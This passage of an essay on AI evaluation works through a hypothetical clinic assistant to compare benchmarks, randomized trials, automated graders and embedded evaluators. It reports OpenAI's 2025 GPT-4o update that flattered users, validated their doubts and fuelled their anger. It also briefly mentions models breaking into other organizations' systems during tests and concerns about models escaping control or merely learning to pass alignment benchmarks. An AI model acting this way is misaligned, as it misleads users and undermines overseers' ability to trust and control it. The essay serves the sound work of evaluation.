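Knowledge can spread between the groups even if nobody cheats. A nurse who drafts replies with the assistant may learn a useful question from it and teach it to a colleague who works without it, which makes the assistant look less helpful than it is. The clinic could assign whole teams instead of individuals, but patients of the same nurse tend to have similar results, so each additional patient of that nurse provides less information. If every nurse saw 20 patients and the results of any two of those patients had a correlation of 0.05, the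 required number of patients would grow by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. The clinic would then need about 760 patients and 38 nurses in each group, far more nurses than a small clinic has.

Participants also know whether they are using AI. A patient who expects good advice from the assistant may follow it more carefully, and one who distrusts the assistant may not follow it at all. Drug trials can use a placebo to hide which treatment a patient is getting, but there is no convincing placebo for a conversation. The guidelines suggest giving the comparison group a similar screen with the AI turned off, and not telling the people who grade the results which group each one came from. But if the clinic's patients will have the same expectations in normal use, those expectations are arguably part of the effect the clinic wants to measure.

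### Volunteers and late results

Random assignment doesn't make the people in a trial typical of everyone else. If a clinic invites patients by email, it will mostly get people who read email and don't mind talking to a machine. Some refusals are directly related to the benefit being measured, as when developers in METR's study withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Some of the people who matter most can't take part in real-world tests. Researchers can't recruit bioterrorists, so studies of misuse rely on students or professionals, who have different motives and skills. In other cases the right people are too expensive, so one interviewee studied legal work with law students instead of practicing lawyers. Researchers also have to limit what participants can try. Another interviewee explained that finding no benefit along one route to a weapon doesn't rule out a benefit along routes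 nobody tested.

The 33 guidelines offer a template for keeping claims within these limits. A researcher names the people and the task, the kind of access to AI, the size of the effect with its margin of error, the alternative and the length of the study. The clinic's claim might read: "Among adults who messaged this clinic between January and June, being offered the assistant raised the share who reached the right care on their first try by 6 points (95% interval 1 to 11), compared with the phone line alone." This is narrower than "AI improves access to care", but the clinic could defend all of it. The clinic would need more evidence to say the same about children or next year's model.

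Some effects appear only after the trial is over. According to the guidelines, mental and psychological harms may emerge only after long use, or when the tool is taken away. Nurses who have relied on the assistant for a year may work well with it but struggle when it breaks down. To find out whether they have lost any skill, the clinic would have to measure their work without the assistant, perhaps on one day each month, and compare it with their work before they started using it. The guidelines advise researchers to list such harms before the trial starts and to look for them in the same way in both groups.

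A clinic can get some of this evidence more cheaply by introducing the assistant in stages. If it can't set up every patient at once, it could choose at random who goes first and compare those patients with the ones still waiting. One interviewee thought companies were missing this opportunity, since many already release products in phases. But the comparison ends when everyone has the assistant, so it can't show effects that take years to appear.

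Readers also see only some of these studies. Of the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine had been published, four were under review, and the researchers didn't expect to publish the other three because of commercial or security concerns. One interviewee complained that developers' summaries often omit whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project.

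Researchers don't agree on what "uplift" means. According to the 33 guidelines, RAND uses the word for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Security Institute has used it for the help that AI gives to people who want to do harm, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. The word also suggests an improvement, although AI made people slower in some trials.

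NIST could help settle the vocabulary and methods once it finishes SP 2400-801, its draft guidance on uplift. The 33 guidelines draw on well-tested methods from other fields, but nobody has yet checked whether following the whole set produces better AI studies.

### A trial can measure the wrong thing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

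In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had passed both kinds of test. Its offline evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, live trials that give different versions of a product to different users, the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the test results and users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

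The live trial probably measured what it was designed to measure. People did like the new version, at least in the short run, and that was part of the problem. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI believes this weakened the influence of the training signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' approval was thus both a training target and a measure the company used to judge the model, which is how Goodhart's law can affect a test with real people.

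*Principles and Guidelines* calls a well-measured effect on a badly chosen outcome "a credible answer to the wrong question". A larger trial would only have given OpenAI a more precise answer to the same question. OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy before release, although its staff had discussed the risk, and its A/B tests didn't collect the information needed to detect it.

The clinic could make the same mistake with patient satisfaction. Suppose 95 of 100 patients worried about a headache have nothing serious. An assistant that told all 100 not to worry would be right 95 times and would probably get excellent ratings. Even the other five patients might rate it highly, because they would rate the conversation before learning what was wrong. A more careful assistant that asked awkward questions and sent 15 people to a doctor could be much safer but get worse reviews.

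A better main outcome would be whether patients who needed urgent care got it in time. The clinic should choose this outcome before the trial begins, so it can't afterward pick whichever result looks best, and treat satisfaction as a secondary measure. But choosing one main outcome wouldn't protect the clinic from a problem it hadn't thought of. It also needs someone to read conversations, and to take that person seriously when they say something feels wrong. In OpenAI's case, the warning from a few expert testers was more useful than the statistics.

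### Harm and consent

Someone may get hurt in a live trial. The 33 guidelines call for approval from an ethics board and for informed consent, which includes telling participants that they will be dealing with AI and that researchers will record what they do. Researchers should check that participants understand this. Afterward, they should consider offering the AI to the people who went without it.

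Researchers should also decide in advance what would make them stop. If the clinic's assistant missed two heart attacks in the first week, it would be wrong to carry on just to reach 390 patients per group. But stopping as soon as the results look good makes a false finding more likely. If the clinic checked the results five times during the trial and stopped as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05, it would have about a 14% chance of finding a benefit or harm that didn't exist, instead of 5%. It could avoid this by setting a stricter threshold for each check.

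In the European Union, some of this is law. The AI Act exempts most research and testing done before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, sets rules for real-world tests of a listed set of high-risk systems when the tests take place outside regulatory sandboxes (supervised testing programs). The list includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, so the rules might apply to the clinic's assistant if the clinic were in the EU and used it for that purpose. If the assistant counted as a medical device, separate rules for clinical investigations would apply.

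Under Article 60, the developer must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the developer may generally go ahead, unless national law requires explicit permission. Participants must normally give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for their personal data to be deleted. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to have the AI system's decisions reversed or disregarded. The developer must report serious incidents and is liable for damage under ordinary liability laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the article to high-risk AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

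These protections are sensible, but they limit what a trial can show. A test under Article 60 can last at most six months, with one possible six-month extension, so it could easily end before nurses lose a skill or patients change when they seek care. Patients who withdraw may be the ones the assistant served worst, and if they also have their data deleted, the remaining results will look too good. Because people must be able to override the AI, the test measures the AI with that safeguard in place, and the results apply to normal use only if the clinic keeps it.

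Participants' consent also doesn't protect people outside the test. Taylor notes that in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organizations' computer systems during tests.

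## How to weigh the two kinds of evidence together

Once the clinic has a benchmark score and a trial result for an assistant, the manager has to use both to make one decision. Averaging them won't work because they measure different quantities. Suppose the assistant scores 92% on the nurse's questions, give or take 5 points, and 68% of its patients reach the right care, give or take 6. The usual formula for pooling two measurements of the same quantity gives more weight to the more precise one. Here it yields about 82%, which estimates neither the assistant's score on the questions nor the share of patients who reach the right care.

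Researchers have no settled method for weighing benchmark results and real-world tests together. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, includes among the field's open questions how to compare or combine the results of different evaluations and how well tests before release predict what happens afterward. There are good partial answers, and the simplest is to decide in advance what each test is for.

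### Fixing the rules before testing

The clinic could give each test its own question and write down, before anyone runs it, what result would stop the release.

| Question | Test | Result that would block or end use |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant know the right doses? | Benchmark of 300 private questions | One dangerous dose, or a score below 90% |
| Can an outsider get at patients' records? | Two weeks of red teaming | Any successful attack that the vendor can't fix |
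| Do people understand its advice? | Field test with 60 volunteers | More than six volunteers misread an instruction |
| Do more patients reach the right care? | Randomized live trial | A margin of error that includes a loss of more than 3 points |
| Does it stay as good? | Weekly monitoring | Two weeks in a row clearly below the trial's level |

Another clinic might choose different thresholds. It helps to fix them early because people judge evidence differently once they know the results. A manager who has already promised the staff a new assistant will be tempted to dismiss a bad field-test result because the test had only 60 volunteers, and probably wouldn't raise that objection to a good result.

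In this plan, a low benchmark score can rule out an assistant, but a high score only qualifies it for the next test. An assistant that gets doses wrong when a nurse asks clearly is unlikely to do better when a patient asks vaguely, so a low score is usually a good reason to stop. Running the cheap tests first also keeps the worst products from reaching patients.

### Passing every test, or averaging

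The table describes a rule under which the assistant must pass every test. The alternative is to combine the scores, so that a good result can offset a bad one. An assistant with scores of 95, 94, 93, 92 and 40 averages about 83, and would clear an overall pass mark of 80 whatever the 40 was for. The clinic could live with a 40 for friendliness but not with a 40 for recognizing heart attacks. (NIST faced the same choice when it based its CoRIx total on the highest risk score and not the average.)

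The problem can also arise within a single score. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives the example of grading summaries of medical reports. A standard metric may give every key claim equal weight, but a wrong polyp count in a summary of a colonoscopy report could make the whole summary unacceptable. A summary with 19 of 20 claims right would score 95% even if the error was the polyp count.

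Requiring a pass on every test also means rejecting some good products. If a good assistant has a 95% chance of passing each of six tests, and the results are independent, it will pass all six only 74% of the time (0.95⁶). The clinic will turn away more good products with each test it adds, which gives vendors a reason to argue for fewer tests. Allowing retests helps good products but also bad ones. A bad assistant with a 20% chance of passing a test has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three tries, so the clinic should decide beforehand how many tries to allow and use new cases for each.

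A sensible compromise is to require a pass wherever failure could seriously hurt someone, and let the other scores offset each other. The clinic would reject any assistant that failed on dose safety or patient privacy, then choose among the rest by a weighted average of speed, clarity and cost.

### Correcting cheap grades with real outcomes

If the clinic has many automated grades and a few real outcomes for the same kind of conversation, it can combine them by using the outcomes to measure how wrong the grades are and correct for the error. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for this, which builds on older methods from survey research. The paper demonstrates the method on data from several fields, including ecology and astronomy. In astronomy, for example, a program might classify thousands of galaxies and people check a few.

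Suppose a language model grades 10,000 of the assistant's conversations and passes 80% of them. The clinic picks another 200 at random from the same months, has the model grade those too, and phones the patients to find out whether they reached the right care. The model passes 164 of the 200, but only 140 of the patients reached the right care. It wrongly passed 28 conversations and wrongly failed 4.

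On the checked conversations, the automated grades were therefore too high by (28 − 4) / 200, or 12 percentage points. Subtracting this from the grade on the large set gives the estimate:

80% − (82% − 70%) = 68%

The margin of error depends on how much the grader's mistakes vary. Each mistake counts as +1 for a wrong pass, −1 for a wrong fail and 0 for a correct grade. Their average is 0.12 and their variance is 32/200 − 0.12², or 0.1456. The 95% margin is

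1.96 × √(0.1456 / 200 + 0.16 / 10,000) ≈ 0.053

where 0.16 is the variance of the grades on the large set (0.8 × 0.2).

| Evidence | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 automated grades alone | 80% | 0.8 points |
| 200 known outcomes alone | 70% | 6.4 points |
| Both together | 68% | 5.3 points |

The automated grades alone give the most precise estimate, but it is off by about 12 points. The combined estimate is 2 points below the one from the phone calls because the grader passed 82% of the 200 conversations but only 80% of the 10,000. This suggests that the 200 were slightly easier than usual, and the method adjusts for that.

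The gain in precision is modest. To get a margin of 5.3 points from phone calls alone, the clinic would need about 280 of them, so the 10,000 automated grades replaced about 80 calls. A grader that made half as many mistakes of each kind would reduce the margin to 3.9 points. Grading another million conversations would hardly change the 5.3-point margin, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 calls.

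The result might still not settle whether to release the assistant. If the clinic had set a minimum success rate of 65%, the estimate of 68% would pass, but the interval runs from about 63% to 73%, so the true rate could be below the minimum. If the estimate stayed at 68%, the clinic would need about 670 known outcomes with the grader's help, or about 900 without it, to get the lower end of the interval above 65%.

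#### How good does the grader have to be?

A poor grader can make the estimate less precise. If the model had wrongly passed 50 of the 200 conversations and wrongly failed 20, the margin on the combined estimate would be about 8 points, and the clinic would do better to ignore the model's grades. Later versions of the method weight the automated grades, reducing the weight toward zero as the grades become less informative. In the clinic's original example, the best weight is about 0.7, and the estimate becomes 68.6%, give or take 5.1 points.

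*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb, based on simulations, for deciding whether to use an automated grader. They use the squared correlation between the automated grades and human ones, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. A grader is worth using at 0.4 or above and too poor to use below 0.2. The clinic's grader is at about 0.36, just below the 0.4 threshold, although it agrees with the real outcome in 84% of conversations. Arawjo's software does not calculate anything from fewer than 15 human labels.

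Researchers who skip the correction often check that a model's grades agree well with people's and then treat the grades as if people had given them. In Arawjo's simulations, this produced false findings, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect. In one demonstration, the researchers did nearly everything right, including using several judges and two human raters, and still got a highly significant result that was entirely false.

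A small bias is enough to cause this. Suppose two assistants are equally good, but the grader is biased toward long answers and passes 83% of the wordier one's conversations and 80% of the other's. With 10,000 conversations each, the 3-point difference is more than five standard errors. The clinic would wrongly be almost certain that the wordier assistant was better. Checking some real outcomes for each assistant separately would reveal the bias.

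Evaluators can also make the correction by treating the grader as a faulty measuring instrument, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. The clinic's grader passes 136 of the 140 successes (97%) and 28 of the 60 failures (47%). If 80% of all conversations pass, the true success rate that best fits those figures is about 66%, which is close to 68% given the margins. However, not all methods for drawing conclusions from predictions are reliable. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) finds that the approach of Angelopoulos and colleagues keeps errors at the stated rate, while an earlier one does so only under unrealistic assumptions.

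The method has also reached commercial products. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to rankings, such as search results, and validates it on a public benchmark and in a live A/B test. This was difficult because people judged single documents, while the score was for the whole list returned for a query. The clinic would have a similar problem if its grader marked each reply but the outcome was measured for the whole conversation.

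### Robots in simulation and on the table

Robotics researchers have used the same idea to combine simulated and physical trials. Physical trials are slow because somebody has to put the objects back each time, so researchers often report success rates from only 20 to 40 trials. Simulated trials are quick to run, but friction and lighting are hard to imitate.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pick up and put down about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They built a 3D model of each object from a photograph and repeated the trial in simulation with the object in the same place. They measured the simulator's error by comparing the paired results, then used it to correct the results of hundreds of further simulations with objects they didn't own.

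The researchers first tested a control program that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. Its simulated and physical scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulations, the width of the 90% interval for its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.187 to 0.16. Adding simulations reduced the number of physical trials needed for an interval that narrow by more than a quarter. With a more general program, π₀, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%.

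Then they dropped one of the four starting positions, and the benefit disappeared. That position was hard for the robot both in simulation and on the table, so much of the correlation between simulated and physical results came from the difference between it and the easier positions. Among the remaining three, the correlation was about −0.05, and no amount of simulation improved on the physical trials alone. Similarly, the clinic's simulated patients might easily separate a terrible assistant from a good one but be useless for choosing between two good ones.

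Nobody knows the robot's true success rate, so the researchers tested whether their intervals contained the right value by using two versions of the simulator and treating one as reality. Their method passed this test, but a rival method's intervals became less trustworthy as the researchers added simulations.

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares six ways of choosing 100 physical trials that vary the camera's viewpoint, the height of the table and the position of the object. The clinic could similarly phone more of the patients whose conversations are hard for the grader to score. It would have to record each patient's chance of getting a call and adjust for it, or those conversations would count too heavily.

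### Why a public benchmark can't take the grader's place

Prediction-powered inference doesn't assume that the grader is accurate, but in its basic form it does require the checked conversations and the rest to come from the same population. If the 200 checked conversations date from June and the other 10,000 from January, a correction learned from conversations about hay fever would be applied to conversations about flu. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some such shifts, but the evaluator has to know what kind of shift took place.

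The outcomes must also be real and reasonably complete. If the clinic phones 200 patients and only 80 answer, those 80 may differ from the rest, for example because they are at home ill or because they are well enough to talk. Nobody may use the 200 patients' conversations to improve the grader beforehand, either. A grader tuned to those conversations would make fewer mistakes on them than on the others, so the correction would be too small.

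A score on a public benchmark meets none of these conditions. Suppose the assistant gets 92% on licensing-exam questions. The exam writers didn't draw those questions from the clinic's patients, and no question corresponds to a patient whose outcome the clinic could look up. The clinic therefore can't pair exam results with patient outcomes to calculate an average error. It could subtract the trial's 68% from 92% and use the 24-point difference as a correction, but for this assistant that would only return the 68% it already had, and for a different assistant the correction would be a guess.

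Even when all the conditions hold, the method estimates an average, so it would do little to find rare but dangerous advice.

### The lesson of surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have long used surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome they care about. A trial might measure blood pressure instead of waiting years to count strokes.

The best-known warning comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s and compared drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats with a placebo. Patients who took encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested, died more than twice as often as patients on the placebo. It had seemed obvious that the drugs would save lives, because patients who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die.

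The correlation between irregular heartbeats and death was real, but it described how patients differed from one another. The doctors needed to know what would happen to a patient who took the drug, which could suppress the irregular heartbeats and still kill the patient in another way.

The same thing can happen at the clinic. Suppose the vendor releases a new version that gives longer and more thorough answers. The automated grader gives them high scores, but some patients stop reading before they reach the important part.

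| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations the grader passes | 80% | 90% |
| Patients who succeed, when the grader passes the conversation | 82% | 70% |
| Patients who succeed, when the grader fails it | 12% | 10% |
| Patients who succeed overall | 68% | 64% |

The update raised the grade from 80% to 90% but lowered the success rate from 68% to 64%. Checking the correlation within each version would have given false reassurance, because patients in both versions do far better when the grader passes the conversation. The old correction of subtracting 12 points would have put the new success rate at 78%, which is 14 points too high. The clinic needs to make new phone calls after every substantial update.

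To show that a grade is a good surrogate for a real outcome, an evaluator would have to measure both for a series of past changes to a system and see whether the changes that raised one also raised the other. Ten changes would provide ten data points, however many conversations each one involved. The evidence on whether benchmarks rank models correctly in use falls well short of this standard, since it comes from three or five models at a time.

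In AI, a surrogate that worked last year may also stop working because people relied on it, a difficulty that heart drugs don't have. Goodhart's law applies here because, as *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* in *Issues in Science and Technology* points out, the same competitive pressures shape both AI systems and the measurements meant to check them.

Real-world tests also use surrogates, such as patient satisfaction or the experts' ratings of clinicians' decisions in Nairobi. Those ratings improved without any detectable change in patients' health. A trial's result deserves more weight than a benchmark score only to the extent that the trial measures an outcome closer to what the clinic wants for its patients.

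### What to do when the results disagree

A benchmark and a trial can give very different numbers without contradicting each other. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. The claim that an assistant answers clear questions correctly can be true even if the claim that it gets patients to the right care is false.

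If the results seem to conflict, and the margins of error are too small to explain it, the clinic should compare the tasks, users, model version and outcome in the two tests. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report in naming inflated scores and unrealistic test conditions as two common reasons that tests fail to predict real-world performance. The four comparisons help to distinguish between these explanations. The clinic should then run a small test whose result would differ depending on which explanation is right.

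#### A high score and poor results in use

The assistant scored 92% on the nurse's questions, but only 52% of patients made the right decision about their care, a 40-point gap that the clinic needs to explain.

The nurse could start with a random 200 of the patients' conversations and rewrite each patient's problem as a clear question, adding any facts the patient left out. The clinic would then run both the rewritten questions and the patients' own messages through two versions of the product, the one the vendor used for the benchmark and the one the clinic installed. Suppose it gets these results:

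| | Version the vendor tested | Version the clinic installed |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's rewritten questions | 91% | 89% |
| Patients' own messages | 70% | 68% |

Scores on the rewritten questions are almost as high as on the original benchmark, so the topics were a fair choice and account for about 1 point of the drop. The change of version accounts for 2 points, and the patients' wording accounts for 21, making it the largest problem. The remaining 16 points, from 68% to 52%, are lost after the assistant has given a correct answer.

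The way the outcome was measured could explain some of those 16 points. If the nurse phones the patients and finds that 6 in every 100 wanted to follow the advice but couldn't get an appointment, those 6 points are due to a shortage of appointments, which a better assistant wouldn't fix. The other 10 would be patients who misunderstood the advice or didn't trust it.

This accounting is rough, because replaying a patient's messages can't show how that patient would have answered a different reply, and the size of each step can depend on the order of the steps. But the clinic can use it to decide what to test next. It could randomly assign patients to the current assistant or to one that asks two questions before giving advice. If the wording is the problem, the second group should do clearly better. If it doesn't, the clinic has avoided buying a more capable model to fix a problem that the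 model didn't cause.

If scores on the rewritten questions had been only 65% for both versions, the likely explanation would be that the benchmark was too easy or its questions had leaked, and the clinic should stop trusting the 92%.

#### A low score and good results in use

Now suppose an assistant scores only 74% on the benchmark, but in a trial 60% of patients with it reach the right care, compared with 50% of those without it. The manager could be right to ignore the benchmark, since patient outcomes matter most, but that depends on why the score was low.

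The benchmark might be at fault. Its grader may reject correct answers for their format, or half its questions may concern rare drugs the clinic never prescribes. The nurse can check in an afternoon by reading the 26 wrong answers. If 15 are actually correct and another 6 are about drugs nobody at the clinic takes, only 5 are still a concern.

People might also be correcting the assistant's mistakes. If nurses read each reply before it goes out, the trial measured the assistant and the nurses together, and the result is valid as long as the nurses keep reading carefully. The clinic could count how many replies the nurses change, and it shouldn't use the trial to justify removing their review.

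The trial may have been too small or too short for the failures to appear. Suppose the benchmark shows that the assistant answers 30% of overdose questions incorrectly, and one patient in 200 asks about an overdose. A trial with 390 patients using the assistant would have a 56% chance of including no wrong answers about overdoses. Here the good trial result and the bad benchmark result are both correct, and the clinic should act on both. It could adopt the assistant and send every message that mentions an overdose straight to a nurse.

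Or the trial may have measured something too easy, such as whether patients liked the assistant. The clinic could follow up with the same patients to find out what happened to them.

Neither kind of evidence should automatically outweigh the other. A trial usually gives a better estimate of the average benefit because it includes the patients. But a benchmark can be more informative about rare situations such as overdoses, because an evaluator can include many such cases instead of waiting for them to happen.

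### What firms did in Singapore

Companies that have to test a product in a few weeks rarely run a randomized trial. The AI Verify Foundation organized a pilot in 2025 that paired 17 organizations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarizing medical reports, an airport's chatbot and a bank's tool for writing emails. Almost all were already in use, and in 12 of the 17, a person checked the output as part of the work.

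Testers used standard benchmarks in only five cases, mostly for general risks such as toxic content, because no public benchmark could show whether a chatbot answered correctly from a company's own documents. They simulated unusual situations in ten cases, used test data made for the application in nine, and did red teaming in seven. Finding suitable data was a major challenge for 13 of the 17.

Testers relied on both people and language models to grade the results, each in 13 or 14 cases. Many had people check a sample of the model's grades. Prediction-powered inference uses the same kind of data, but to correct an estimate rather than to calibrate the judge model. The foundation describes only some testers as using statistical methods to check their judge models.

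The testing of Changi General Hospital's tool shows how to locate a fault. The tool extracts facts from a patient's reports and recommends a schedule of follow-up examinations. Softserve, the testing firm, compared the final recommendation with an expert's. It also compared the extracted facts with the expert's version, and the recommendation with the one those facts should lead to under the medical guideline. These two additional checks help locate the source of an error, which the first comparison alone cannot do. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the tool has misapplied the guideline, whereas wrong facts mean it has misread the reports.

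One firm made thousands of adversarial attacks on the chatbot at Changi Airport, while another simulated a range of ordinary travelers. The testers also measured how often the chatbot refused requests it should have answered, which kept it from looking safe merely because it was unhelpful.

Most of the tests used only a few hundred cases, and many took the two teams 50 to 100 hours in total. Such tests provide little evidence about rare failures. If a system fails on 0.01% of prompts, it takes about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure. A guest article in the foundation's report, by a co-founder of Guardrails AI, gives the number as about 10,000, which would provide only a 63% chance.

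The pilot is good evidence of how firms choose tests when they have to assess a particular product, but it provides almost no evidence of whether they chose well. The foundation deliberately didn't ask to see the test results, and the testers couldn't use live production data, so nobody could compare the tests with what happened to the people using the applications.

### Access for evaluators is not yet evidence

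The same gap exists at the largest AI companies. Outside evaluators have often had limited model access, information and time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. In September 2026, the leaders of several companies promised to let evaluators work inside them, with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, Brookings responded in *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, which distinguished access from evidence and asked how to make sure the results of this access are useful.

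To reach a finding, an evaluator needs something definite to check as well as access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior and so has an interest in the outcome, warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings.

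Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to verify yet. Companies don't usually make structured safety claims that an outsider could prove wrong, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. An evaluator working inside the company would face the same problem, although access to the training process might help to solve it.

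The clinic can learn more from the assistant's logs by using them to check a specific claim. A nurse who spends a week reading logs at the vendor's invitation may come back impressed but have nothing to report. If the vendor claims that the assistant tells everyone with chest pain to call an ambulance, the nurse can pull 300 random conversations that mention chest pain and count the exceptions. Finding none would mean that the true rate of exceptions is probably below 1%, while finding five would mean that the claim is false.

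Readers also need reason to trust whoever did the counting. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that AI companies don't own, that do no other significant business with them, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. It says evaluators should have full control over what they write and should disclose their methods and the terms of their access. The letter also asks companies to embed several organizations and encourage them to say where their conclusions differ. That would be particularly useful when tests conflict, because a single agreed report could hide the conflict from outsiders.

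The arrangements are limited so far. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports that the state of the science and the field's independence both remain in question.
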